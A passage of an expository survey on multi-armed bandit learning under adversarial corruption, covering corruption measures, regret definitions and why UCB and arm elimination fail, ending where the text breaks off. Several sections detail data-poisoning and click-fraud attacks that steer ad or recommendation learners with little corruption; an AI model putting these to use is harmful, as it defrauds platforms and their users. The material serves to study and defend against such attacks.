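# Online learning when most data are random and an adversary corrupts the rest

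## Learning from random data, from adversarial data, and from a mixture

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program makes decisions one after another and uses each result as data for the next decision. For example, a web platform shows a visitor an ad, records whether the visitor clicks, and uses that record to choose an ad for the next visitor. How well such a program can perform depends on how its data arise, and the theory developed around two opposite assumptions. In the stochastic model, every result is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution. In the adversarial model, an opponent may set every result at will. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, call the first assumption too optimistic and the second too pessimistic.

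Much real data falls between the random and adversarial cases. Most records are random, but fraud or accident has altered the rest, and the platform does not know which ones. The research described here aims to develop learners that keep most of the learning speed possible with random data, and whose performance declines only gradually as the altered share grows.

### The bandit protocol

The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines that pay differently. Suppose a platform has K ads and one space on its page. Each page view is a round, and the number of rounds, T, is the horizon. Each ad is an arm, meaning one of the K options the learner (here, the platform) can choose in a round. In every round the platform picks an arm and observes only that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1. Here the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Slivkins's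 textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this bandit feedback. Because of it, the platform has to use some page views to explore ads it knows little about instead of showing the ad that looks best.

In the stochastic model, every arm has a fixed mean reward that the platform does not know. The gap Δ of an arm is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. If the best ad gets a click on 30% of page views and another ad on 10%, the second ad has a gap of 0.2.

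Regret measures what the platform lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. Realised regret is the total reward of the best fixed arm in hindsight minus the learner's total in the run that occurred. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm in expectation. It is the weaker measure because lucky runs can offset runs with heavy losses. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, prefer bounds on realised regret for that reason. In the stochastic model, pseudo-regret is the sum over all arms of the expected number of pulls times the arm's gap. If nobody has tampered with the rewards, true and observed rewards are the same, so regret can be computed from either.

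### When every reward is random

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret in the stochastic model can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, and that no strategy does better in the long run. The usual bound is of order log T/Δ, summed over all arms except the best. Telling an arm with gap Δ from the best one takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls, and each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the arms closest to the best contribute the most to the bound.

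*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) presents UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), an algorithm that attains this bound. UCB1 tries each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's observed average plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. An arm can have the highest estimate because its average is high or because the platform has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to pull it.

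Active arm elimination, which the textbook calls Successive Elimination and credits to Even-Dar and colleagues, reaches the same order of regret by a more transparent route, and several of the corruption-tolerant algorithms build on it. All K arms start out active. The learner pulls the active arms in rotation and keeps, for each arm, its observed average and its number of pulls n. Around each average it draws an interval that extends on either side by the confidence width, the distance by which the average may plausibly miss the true mean:

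width = √(log(2KT/δ)/n)

The logarithm is natural, and δ is the failure probability the operator will accept. After each pull, the learner compares the active arms. If one arm's average exceeds another's by more than the sum of their widths, their intervals don't overlap, and the learner permanently drops the lower arm. Once only one arm remains, the platform shows that ad in every remaining round.

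The width comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average differs from the mean by more than w is at most 2·exp(−2nw²). With the width above as w, this bound is 2(δ/2KT)². There are K arms and at most T possible values of n, and the sum of the bounds over all of them is below δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its true mean throughout the run.

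Given that, the best arm is never eliminated. Eliminating it would require a worse arm's average to lead by more than the sum of both widths, which is impossible when each average lies within one width of its mean. Every worse arm is eventually eliminated. When two arms have had n pulls each, the best arm's observed lead is at least Δ minus two widths, and elimination requires a lead of more than two widths, so the worse arm is eliminated by the time four widths are less than Δ. That takes about 16·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls. Multiplying by the loss of Δ per pull gives a regret of order log(KT/δ)/Δ for each worse arm.

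With ten ads, a million page views and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 21.4. The width is 0.46 after 100 showings, which is too wide to be much use to the platform, and 0.046 after 10,000. Barring the 1% chance of failure, an ad with a gap of 0.2 drops out within about 8,600 showings, losing the platform about 1,700 clicks. For a gap of 0.02, the formula gives 857,000 showings. Each of the ten ads gets only 100,000 in an even rotation, so the ad may survive to the end. This does limited harm because each showing loses only 0.02 clicks on average. The textbook also gives a bound of order √(KT log T) that holds however small the gaps are.

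### When an adversary sets every reward

Some data have no stable distribution to learn. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give the example of choosing a route for packets through a network whose costs shift in ways no fixed distribution describes. Their model makes no statistical assumptions. Each arm has an arbitrary sequence of rewards, one for each round, and the benchmark is the arm with the highest total.

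A learner in this model has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict the next pull can give that arm a low reward. Exp3, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, keeps a weight for each arm. It spreads a small share γ of the probability evenly over all arms and divides the rest in proportion to their weights. After each pull, it divides the observed reward by the probability of drawing that arm. This compensates for arms that are seldom drawn, so the reward estimates are correct on average. The weight of the drawn arm then grows exponentially with its estimate. If γ is tuned to the horizon T, expected regret with K arms is at most 2.63√(TK ln K), whatever the rewards. For ten ads and a million page views, this bound is about 12,600 clicks.

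No algorithm can keep regret below order √(KT) in general, and Auer and colleagues prove this limit using random rewards, with no adversary. They choose the reward distributions to suit the horizon T. In the textbook's version, one arm leads the others by order √(K/T), which is just too small to detect in T rounds. The logarithmic bound of Lai and Robbins keeps the distributions fixed as T grows, so any gap eventually becomes detectable. Random data therefore do not improve the worst case by much, but they help when the gaps are reasonably large. Ignoring constants, if all nine inferior ads have a gap of 0.2, the sum of log T/Δ is about 620, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT). With a hundred times as many page views, the figures are about 830 and 32,000.

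Neither kind of algorithm does well on the data the other was designed for. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, point out that UCB1 can suffer regret proportional to T against an adversary, so its average regret per round may never shrink. Exp3 in its original form has regret of order √T even when all rewards are random, because it keeps exploring at the same rate even when one option is clearly best. In the running example, the exploration rate γ is about 0.37%, so about 3,700 of the million page views go to an ad drawn evenly from all ten.

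### Data that fit neither model

Online advertising would fit the stochastic model well if there were no click fraud. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it. This lowers the ad's observed click rate, so the learner shows it less often and a competitor benefits. The bot only has to act like a visitor and needs no access to the platform's systems. Rivals can similarly mislead a recommendation system by posting fake reviews of a restaurant. Lykouris and colleagues also give an example without fraud, in which building work next door makes a good restaurant temporarily unpleasant and the ratings from those weeks understate its usual quality.

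Unusual events can disrupt data as much as a malicious adversary can. Esfandiari, Korula and Mirrokni (2017), in *Online Allocation with Traffic Spikes*, start with the example of breaking news, which sends a burst of unforeseen searches and page views to a site whose traffic otherwise follows the forecast. They knew of no large internet advertising system that ran the published stochastic allocation algorithms unmodified, and they stress that these algorithms react slowly to such spikes. In retail, Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2019), in *Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, point to holiday seasons, when the purchases of many customers in a row may be a poor guide to demand in the rest of the year.

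A block of unusual customers, such as the holiday shoppers, skews the learner's averages, so it is not enough to treat their records as extra noise, which tends to average out when it is spread evenly over the whole run. The skew is worst near the start, when the learner has few other records to offset it. Both UCB1 and active arm elimination make their most consequential choices on small early samples, so an adversary would target those samples.

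Advertising also has the best public counts of how common such records are. Invalid traffic is the industry's term for ad views or clicks that do not come from a real, interested person. TAG's *European Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2025) put invalid traffic at 10.36% of European display and video advertising that had gone through little or no filtering, and at about 1% where at least one company in the supply chain held TAG's anti-fraud certificate. The estimates rest mainly on data for 2023, the higher one averages the measurements of four detection vendors, and TAG has an interest in showing a wide difference. The Association of National Advertisers, a trade body, reports a much lower figure for the companies in its benchmark, which lost 0.1% of their automated ad spending to invalid traffic in the second quarter of 2026 (ANA, 2026). It developed the benchmark with an arm of TAG and a technology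 firm. The companies share detailed logs of their purchases, so their traffic is probably cleaner than most.

Much of the spread in these rates comes from where they are measured. TAG found the lowest rates at the agency's end of the chain, after three or more rounds of filtering, and higher ones close to the publisher. An operator therefore needs the rate at the point where the learner receives its data, and a published average is a poor substitute. Even a low rate matters, because one per cent of a million page views is 10,000 rounds, about three times the √(KT) of the running example. Invalid traffic corresponds only roughly to the corrupted rounds in the theory, however, because it includes harmless crawlers that may visit every ad alike and excludes both the fraud that detectors miss and real customers who behave unusually for a week in December.

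### How the mixed model took shape

Peter Huber proposed the contamination model for partly bad data in 1964, long before anyone applied it to online decisions. In this model, each record comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary other distribution with probability ε. The task was to estimate a quantity from a complete data set, and the contaminating distribution was the same for every record.

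Mixed models for online decisions came from ad allocation, where a platform assigns each arriving page view to one of several advertisers with limited budgets. In 2012 Mirrokni and colleagues studied whether a single algorithm could do well both on requests in random order and on requests chosen by an adversary. In 2015 Esfandiari and colleagues instead mixed the two kinds of request in one sequence, where a known number follow a forecast and an adversary adds an unknown number of others. Allocation is easier than a bandit problem in one respect, because the platform knows what an assignment would earn before making it. A bandit learner sees an arm's reward only after pulling it, so a false record also changes which data it gathers next.

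Bandit research, too, began with the two extremes. Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm starts by assuming that rewards are random, checks after each round whether the rewards so far fit that assumption, and switches permanently to a version of Exp3 if they don't. Such "best of both worlds" algorithms guarantee low regret when all rewards are random and when all are adversarial. Work on mixtures aims to cover the cases in between, with regret that stays close to the stochastic rate when corruption is slight and rises gradually as corruption increases. Bubeck and Slivkins had already suggested a step in this direction, which was to study rewards that are random except during a few brief periods when an adversary sets them.

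In 2014, Seldin and Slivkins allowed some contamination, provided that the adversary fixed it in advance and that it shrank no gap by more than half. Lykouris and colleagues removed both conditions in 2018. Their adversary can react to earlier rounds and can make all its changes at the start. Its limit is the corruption level C, the total size of its changes over the whole run. Their algorithm is agnostic, meaning that it doesn't need to know C.

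A year later, Chen and colleagues applied Huber's model to a retailer that shows each customer up to k of its N products and learns from what they buy. They loosened the model in two ways to account for the holiday season. Outlier customers may change their behaviour from one round to the next, and they may arrive at any time, even all in a row, as long as they make up at most εT of the T rounds. This limits the number of bad rounds but not how misleading each can be, whereas C measures the total size of the changes.

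## Stating what the adversary may change and how regret is counted

The meaning of a statement such as "regret rises in proportion to the corruption" depends on how corruption is measured, what the adversary knows when it acts, and which rewards count towards regret. Published results differ on all three, often while using the same symbol C, so an operator can easily misread a bound.

An example shows how much the definitions differ. A platform has five ads and 10,000 page views. Ordinary visitors click on ad A 30% of the time and on each of the other four 10% of the time, so each of those four has a gap of 0.2. Bots make 200 of the page views. In one version, they are boycott bots, which never click on A and otherwise behave like ordinary visitors, much like the bot in the click-fraud example of Lykouris and colleagues. In the other, they are click bots, which always click on ad B and otherwise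 behave like ordinary visitors. An ad's true reward in a bot's round is the click, or lack of one, that an ordinary visitor would have produced.

### Measuring the corruption

The simplest measure is the number of corrupted rounds, here 200. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a paper on bandits in which the learner first sees some information about each visitor, uses this measure, denoted C. Dividing the count by the horizon gives the contamination rate ε of Chen and colleagues, here 2%. Neither figure depends on what the bots did, so a boycott bot adds one to the count even when an ordinary visitor would also have ignored ad A.

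The timing of the corrupted rounds also matters, and a rate does not specify it. In Huber's model, contamination strikes each record independently. Gupta, Koren and Talwar point out in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) that a bandit algorithm then effectively faces an ordinary stochastic problem, in which each arm's mean has moved by at most the contamination rate. At 2%, that shift is too small to hide a gap of 0.2. Chen and colleagues instead allow all 200 outliers to arrive in a row. Gupta and colleagues also mention an intermediate model by Kapoor and others, in which the corrupted share of the rounds so far may never exceed the rate. At 2%, the first 200 rounds could then contain at most four corrupted ones.

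The corruption level C of Lykouris and colleagues depends on the size of the changes. Write s_t(a) for the true reward of arm a in round t, and r_t(a) for its reward after the adversary has acted. Then

C = Σ_t max_a |r_t(a) − s_t(a)|

C is the largest change to any arm in each round, summed over the run. Clicks are 0 or 1, so a boycott bot adds 1 to C if an ordinary visitor would have clicked on A, and 0 otherwise. The expected total is 0.3 × 200 = 60. A click bot adds 1 whenever an ordinary visitor would have ignored B, for an expected total of 0.9 × 200 = 180. A lower-bound proof in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same accounting, under which suppressing clicks that are already rare adds little to C.

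The actual total varies from run to run, and for the boycott bots it usually falls between about 47 and 73. Lykouris and colleagues call an instance C-corrupted only if the total stays within C on every possible run, so here C = 200. Gupta and colleagues treat the total as a random quantity and state their guarantee in terms of the value it takes. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, measures the change in expected rewards, which is exactly 60.

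Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, C never exceeds the number of corrupted rounds, which never exceeds εT. An operator can't compute C from the logs, which hold only the altered rewards, but can bound it using an estimate of the invalid traffic. A small C doesn't imply that few rounds were corrupted. If the rewards were ratings on a fine scale, an adversary could lower one arm's reward by 0.01 in all 10,000 rounds, and C would be only 100 even though every round was corrupted.

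Lykouris and colleagues also define a separate total for each arm, C(a) = Σ_t |r_t(a) − s_t(a)|. In their refined regret bound, the term for an inferior arm depends only on the larger of its own total and the best arm's total. The boycott bots tamper with the best ad, so their 60 units enter the terms for all four weaker ads. The click bots tamper three times as much, but their tampering enters only the term for B.

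Work on allocating budgets or goods measures corruption by how far each round's distribution is from the average distribution over all rounds. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Balseiro and colleagues sum this distance over rounds and call the result the mean deviation. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022) averages it over rounds instead.

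The distance between a boycott bot and an ordinary visitor is 0.3, measured on the clicks that a page view would yield. The average distribution is 98% ordinary, so each bot round lies 0.294 from it and each ordinary round lies 0.006 from it. The 200 bot rounds together contribute 58.8, and so do the 9,800 ordinary rounds, for a total of about 118. Half of the measured corruption comes from rounds the adversary did not corrupt, because the bots shift the average. Both papers require the rounds to be independent, so their adversary cannot react to the learner's past choices.

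The table gives all the measures for both kinds of bot, with expected values where the total is random. The last row counts only changes to the ad the learner showed, assuming it showed all five ads equally often.

| Measure | Boycott bots | Click bots |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rounds | 200 | 200 |
| Contamination rate ε | 2% | 2% |
| Corruption level C | 60 | 180 |
| Corruption of ad A | 60 | 0 |
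| Corruption of ad B | 0 | 180 |
| Summed distance from the average distribution | 118 | 353 |
| Changes to the ad shown | 12 | 36 |

### What the adversary knows when it acts

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. Each arm's distribution produces a true reward.
3. The adversary sees these true rewards, the learner's probabilities, and the rewards and choices of all earlier rounds. It may replace each arm's reward with any number between 0 and 1.
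4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities, and observes that arm's altered reward and nothing else.

This adversary knows more than a real bot could, since no bot can tell what an ordinary visitor would have clicked on in its place. Only the result of the draw in step 4 is hidden from the adversary. Hiding it doesn't protect active arm elimination, because that algorithm pulls arms in a fixed rotation.

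The protocol covers the boycott bots that motivated it, even though the adversary must act before the ad is drawn and a bot decides whether to click only after seeing the ad. The adversary sets a reward for every arm, so it can specify the bot's response to each ad in advance, with no click for ad A and ordinary behaviour for the other four. The draw then determines which response takes effect. A vector of responses, one per ad, can therefore describe any bot that reacts to the ad it sees.

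Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, use this argument to reconcile two ways of describing adversaries. A weak adversary fixes its changes before the learner draws an arm, and a strong one acts after seeing the arm. Since a strong adversary could have drawn up its response to every arm beforehand, seeing the draw does not widen the range of things it can do. What differs is the bill. A weak adversary pays for the largest change in its plan, whichever arm the learner draws, and a strong one pays only for the change to the arm pulled:

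strong corruption = Σ_t |r_t(a_t) − s_t(a_t)|, where a_t is the arm pulled in round t

For the same set of changes, this sum can never exceed C. A strong adversary can therefore make more changes with a fixed budget, because only some of them count against it. With five ads shown equally often, the boycott bots' 200 rounds use about 12 units under the strong measure and 60 under the weak one. A strong adversary with 60 units could keep up the boycott for about 1,000 rounds.

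The advantage grows if the attack succeeds. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary that spoils the best arm's reward whenever the learner pulls it. The learner's estimate of this arm soon falls and it seldom pulls the arm again, so the adversary rarely has to intervene. For some algorithms, a budget of order log T can be enough to cause regret proportional to T. A weak adversary would have to spoil the best arm in every round, which requires a budget proportional to T.

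Learners such as Exp3 are also vulnerable because they divide each observed reward by the probability of the draw. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains how a strong adversary exploits this. Suppose the learner shows an ad with probability 1%. Changing one click on this ad then moves the learner's estimate of the ad's total reward by 100. When a weak adversary chooses a round to corrupt, the learner has only a 1% chance of drawing the ad in that round, so each unit of the adversary's budget moves the estimate by 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the ad, so each unit moves the estimate by 100.

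Which account suits a threat depends on what limits the attacker. A botnet uses up a visit whichever ad the page displays, so it is limited by its number of visits, and the number of corrupted rounds or the weak account describes it well. Someone who can edit click records afterwards, and risks detection with each edit, is closer to a strong adversary. An operator facing that threat needs a bound proved against strong adversaries. According to Wang and colleagues, they can do up to K times more damage than weak ones with the same known budget.

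The names vary between papers. Wang and colleagues reserve "weak" for an adversary that fixes everything before the run begins. They call the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues "medium" and its changes "corruption", and they call a strong adversary's changes "attacks". Ito calls the two kinds of change "oblivious" and "targeted" corruption.

### Which rewards count towards regret

Regret is the best fixed arm's total reward minus the learner's total reward. When rewards are corrupted, both totals can be computed from either the true or the corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues use the corrupted rewards in their main definition, while Di and Gu, as well as Wang and colleagues, use the true ones.

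Suppose the learner in the episode shows A in 9,000 rounds and B in 1,000, and the bots see each of these ads 100 times. On true rewards, expected regret is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 clicks. With boycott bots, regret on corrupted rewards is 170, because the learner lost 30 clicks to the boycott, whereas always showing A would have lost 60. With click bots, it is 110, because the bots add 90 clicks that no customer made to the learner's total.

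The two versions of regret differ by at most 2C. Replacing corrupted rewards with true ones changes any fixed arm's total by at most the sum of the largest changes in each round, which is at most C. The learner's total also changes by at most C, so the difference between the two totals changes by at most 2C. Since this holds for every fixed arm, it holds for the best one, even if the best arm is not the same in both versions.

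A simple case reaches this limit. One arm's true reward is always 1 and another's is always 0. The adversary swaps their rewards in C rounds, where C is at most half the total, and the learner happens to pull the worse arm in exactly those rounds. The learner's regret is C on the true rewards and −C on the corrupted ones.

If a bound already contains a term proportional to C, switching between regret on corrupted rewards and regret on true rewards changes the bound only by a constant factor. Otherwise the switch can weaken the bound considerably. Ito proves a bound that grows only with the square root of C, but it holds for corrupted rewards, and converting it to true rewards adds a term proportional to C. Exp3's guarantee of order √T also applies to corrupted rewards, at any level of corruption. As Gupta and colleagues explain, such an algorithm may have large regret in the ordinary rounds,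 offset by negative regret in the corrupted ones.

This is why they consider corrupted rewards the wrong basis for measuring regret in cases of click fraud and fake reviews. The platform wants to do well with real customers, and a bot's clicks should not improve its score. Gupta and colleagues suggest counting only the uncorrupted rounds, which gives a regret of 180 clicks in the episode with either kind of bot. One round can change the difference between two arms by at most 1, so this figure differs from each of the others by at most the number of corrupted rounds. Lykouris and colleagues note that regret should also be measured with true rewards in the case of spam.

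When demand really surges, regret should be counted in corrupted rewards, although the word "corrupted" is misleading here. If breaking news brings in visitors who are keen on ad B, their clicks are worth as much as any others, and the "true" rewards are only what would have happened on a quiet day. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) lists shifting distributions among the sources of corruption, and accordingly uses corrupted rewards for both the algorithm and its benchmark. Corrupted rewards also suit the restaurant beside a building site, since its guests really did have a worse evening. Ito's rule is to use true rewards if the adversary has altered only what the learner observes, and corrupted rewards if the outcomes themselves have changed.

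The holiday season is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues value the products displayed in each round at what typical customers would be expected to spend on them, so the regret doesn't include what outlier customers actually spend. This suits a retailer looking for the best range for the whole year, but it is a poor fit for a toy shop because much of its income arrives in December.

The choice between realised regret and pseudo-regret also matters more once an adversary is involved. Suppose an adversary tosses a coin before the first round to decide which of two arms will give reward 1 in every round, while the other gives 0. A learner that always pulls the first arm has zero pseudo-regret, because both arms are equally good in expectation. But with probability 1/2, its realised regret on these rewards is T, the number of rounds.

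Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of pseudo-regret that adds up the true gaps of the arms the learner pulled. No gap is negative, so a good run cannot offset a bad one, and they prove a bound that holds with high probability for a single run. If this bound is B, realised regret on true rewards is at most B plus an extra term. When no gap is too small to detect within the horizon, that term is of order √(B·log(1/δ)/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap and δ the accepted failure probability. For B = 200, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, it is about 68 clicks, ignoring constants. Measuring regret on corrupted rewards instead adds up to 2C more.

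### Models that resemble corruption

In a drifting environment, the distribution changes and may not change back. Suppose A's click rate drops from 30% to 5% halfway through the episode and stays there. If we treat this drop as corruption, it adds at least 0.25 to the expected value of C in each later round, or 1,250 by the end. A would still count as the best ad under the "true" rewards, although it is now the worst. The corruption model fits disturbances that end, so an operator who expects lasting change needs a benchmark that also changes.

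Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, let the mean rewards drift freely as long as the differences between arms stay the same. If every ad gains five percentage points at weekends, the gaps do not change, so this does not count as corruption in their model. An adversary may also corrupt these drifting rewards, and C counts only the adversary's changes.

Heavy-tailed noise also produces extreme values, but they come from the arm's own distribution. They are independent of one another and of the learner's choices, and they contribute to the mean that the learner wants to estimate. Methods for such noise limit the influence of single extreme records. These methods help little against the bots, because each bot record is an ordinary 0 or 1 and the harm comes from the records all being biased in the same direction.

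*Bandits with adversarial scaling* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2020) gives each arm a fixed quality and lets an adversary multiply all the qualities in a round by a common factor between 0 and 1. The factor might represent how much more readily people click before Christmas than in an ordinary week. It never changes which arm is best, but an advertiser could still exploit it by sending a botnet that clicks on nothing at the start of the run. This prolongs the learner's exploration and earns the advertiser more displays. In the episode, if clicks on different ads are independent, an ordinary visitor would click on at least one of the five ads 54% of the time, so 200 botnet visits would give a C of about 108. An algorithm that tolerates corruption may not tolerate scaling. Tsallis-INF performs well with corrupted rewards, but Lykouris and colleagues found that it recovers very slowly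 from a start without clicks.

*One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Seldin and Slivkins, 2014) defines the most similar setting, the "moderately contaminated" regime. As Zimmert and Seldin state it, by any round t the adversary may have altered at most tΔ/4 observations of an inferior arm with gap Δ, and at most tΔ_min/4 observations of the best arm, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The total number of altered observations may therefore grow in proportion to the horizon. With gaps of 0.2, the limit is t/20 per arm, or 500 observations by the end of the episode, well above the 200 that the bots spoil.

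But the limit applies after every round, and after 200 rounds it is only 10. A block of 200 consecutive boycott visits would exceed it unless the block began after round 3,800, when the learner already has thousands of honest records to weigh against the false ones. C does not restrict when the visits occur.

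## Why standard algorithms fail, and the repair when the corruption level is known

Active arm elimination uses confidence intervals that account only for chance. If false records push the best arm's average further from its true mean than chance would, the learner can drop that arm early and never try it again.

### How false records remove the best arm

Suppose a platform has two ads. Ordinary visitors click on the better ad 60% of the time and on the weaker one 50% of the time. The horizon is one million page views and δ is 0.01, so L = log(2KT/δ) is about 19.8. On clean data, the learner drops the weaker ad once the better ad's average leads by two widths, or 2√(L/n). The expected lead is 0.1, so this takes about 7,900 showings of each ad and costs about 790 clicks. The cautious bound of 16L/Δ² guarantees it within 31,700 showings. (Regret in this example means the expected loss in true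 rewards, and the calculations treat each average as equal to its expected value.)

Now suppose an adversary suppresses every click on the better ad from the first page view. Its average stays at 0 while the weaker ad's average stays near 0.5. The learner drops the better ad once 0.5 exceeds 2√(L/n), which happens when n passes 16L, or about 317 showings. Ordinary visitors would have clicked in 60% of those showings, so the corruption is about 190 units. After dropping the better ad, the platform shows only the weaker one and loses an average of 0.1 clicks per page view. By the end of the run, regret is close to 100,000.

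In general, if the weaker arm has mean m, the learner drops the better arm after about 4L/m² pulls. Since L grows only with the logarithm of T, so does the amount of corruption the attack needs. With 100 million page views, the adversary would need 391 showings and about 234 units of corruption, and the platform would lose nearly 10 million clicks. The adversary can use less corruption by also making the weaker ad earn a click every time. The false lead is then 1 instead of 0.5, and the learner drops the better ad after 80 showings of each, which takes about 88 units.

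These figures assume that the adversary knows the rotation and alters the better ad's reward only when that ad is due to be shown. Bots that cannot predict the rotation would have to make all of the first 634 page views, which is still only 0.06% of the total. This raises C to about 380, because C counts the change to the better ad even in rounds when the platform shows the other one. If the 0.1% rate in the ANA's benchmark applied to page views, bots would make 1,000 of them.

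The attack works because it comes at the start. If it starts after 5,000 clean showings of each ad, the adversary has to outweigh about 3,000 real clicks. That takes about 2,550 spoiled showings and 1,530 units, eight times as much as the early attack. An attack that stops too soon does little harm. If the adversary spoils only the first 200 showings of the better ad, the learner keeps both ads, and honest records gradually dilute the false ones. The learner then drops the weaker ad after about 10,200 showings instead of 7,900, and the platform loses about 230 extra clicks, compared with nearly 100,000 if the adversary had spoiled about 120 more showings.

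### Why UCB fails too

UCB eventually retries every arm, even one with a terrible record, because the margin it adds to an arm's average grows with time. But the margin grows slowly, so the retry can come too late to protect UCB from corruption.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) study a version of UCB whose margin for rewards between 0 and 1 is 1.5√(log t/n), where t is the current round and n is the arm's number of pulls. Suppose the better ad has earned nothing in n showings, and the weaker ad has averaged 0.5 over so many showings that its margin is negligible. UCB shows the better ad again only when that ad's margin reaches 0.5, which happens around round e^(n/9). Doubling n squares the waiting time. After 63 corrupted showings, the next try comes around round 1,100. After 126, it would come around round 1.2 million, after the run has ended.

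An adversary who spoils every showing of the better ad therefore needs to act only about 125 times in a million rounds, using about 75 units of corruption. UCB involves no randomness, so even a weak adversary can predict when each of these showings will occur. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) puts the general threshold at the same order, log T, above which an adversary can make the regret of UCB-type algorithms grow in proportion to T.

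### How little corruption is enough

Research on attacks usually gives the adversary a harder task than causing regret. The adversary must make the learner pull a chosen target arm, which may be the worst one, in almost every round. Jun and colleagues were the first to show that this is possible against UCB and ε-greedy, which pulls the arm with the best average except in a small share of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. Their attacker is a strong adversary that does not know the arms' means. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. The total corruption is of order log T. Raising the target's rewards instead would take far more corruption, since the attacker would have to change the reward in nearly every round once the attack succeeded.

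Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended this result to every algorithm whose regret on clean data is of order log T, even if the attacker does not know which algorithm it faces. Their attacker estimates the gaps from the true rewards it sees, then lowers the rewards of every arm except the target enough to make the target look best. The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary stochastic problem. Because it has low regret on such problems, it soon stops pulling the other arms, so the attacker seldom has to act.

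If the attacker can change individual rewards by any amount, it can mislead UCB with even less total corruption. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the amount needed to about √(log T) and proved that no attack on UCB can do much better, whereas an attack on ε-greedy needs order log T. The reduction comes from a few enormous changes, such as making an arm's first reward hugely negative. Such changes are impossible when the rewards are clicks, which are either 0 or 1.

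All of these attackers see which arm the learner has pulled, but an attacker can succeed without seeing this if the learner relies on simple averages. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) describes a three-stage attack of this kind. The adversary first sets all rewards to 0, so that the learner keeps trying every arm and gathers plenty of false evidence against each. It then sets the target arm's reward to 1 and the others to 0, and finally it stops corrupting rewards. Against UCB, order K log T/μ² corrupted rounds are enough, where μ is the target's true mean. In a 50,000-round simulation with arm means of 0.9 and 0.8, the adversary corrupted only the first 100 rounds, and UCB almost never pulled the better arm again.

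In that simulation, the all-zero stage lasted 34 rounds, or about 17 pulls of each arm. The UCB version tested used a margin of √(log T/n), which is 0.798 after 17 pulls. The better arm had an average of 0, so its average plus the margin was just below the target's true mean of 0.8, and UCB did not return to it even after the corruption ended.

Randomizing the choice of arm does not remove this weakness. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the same simulation, 100 corrupted rounds also misled it, and 300 misled ε-greedy. Xu and colleagues prove that every algorithm that relies only on averages and pull counts, favours higher averages, and learns well from clean data can have regret proportional to T even when the share of corrupted rounds is vanishingly small. These algorithms account for random error in an average but not for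 deliberate bias. Exp3 is outside this class because it does not rely on simple averages.

A more realistic attacker can only add false records, not alter genuine ones. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, found that such an attacker can still steer UCB to the target with order log T fake clicks or reviews, provided that the target's mean is far enough above the lowest possible reward. They tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public film-ratings dataset, with the least popular film as the target. After a million records, the learner had chosen that film 99.68% of the time, compared with 0.02% when they inserted the same number of fake records at random times. The learner had no filter for suspicious records, but the attack worked equally well when the fakes were split into batches of at most ten per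 film.

An attacker may not need access while the learner is running. Many platforms start a learner with old logs, and Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider fake records added to those logs before launch. Against UCB, order K log T fake records are necessary and sufficient if the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward. If the mean is very close to the lowest reward, the attacker needs order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) and has to put a substantial part of the effort into records that favor the target. With ten ads and a million rounds, ignoring constants, this harder case begins at click rates below about 5% and takes about 52,000 fake records instead of 140. An ad that hardly anyone clicks on is difficult to promote this way because real visitors' behavior keeps contradicting the fake records.

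### Widening the confidence intervals

If the platform knows an upper limit C on the corruption, the simplest repair is to allow for it in the confidence width. Lykouris and colleagues add one term:

width = √(L/n) + C/n

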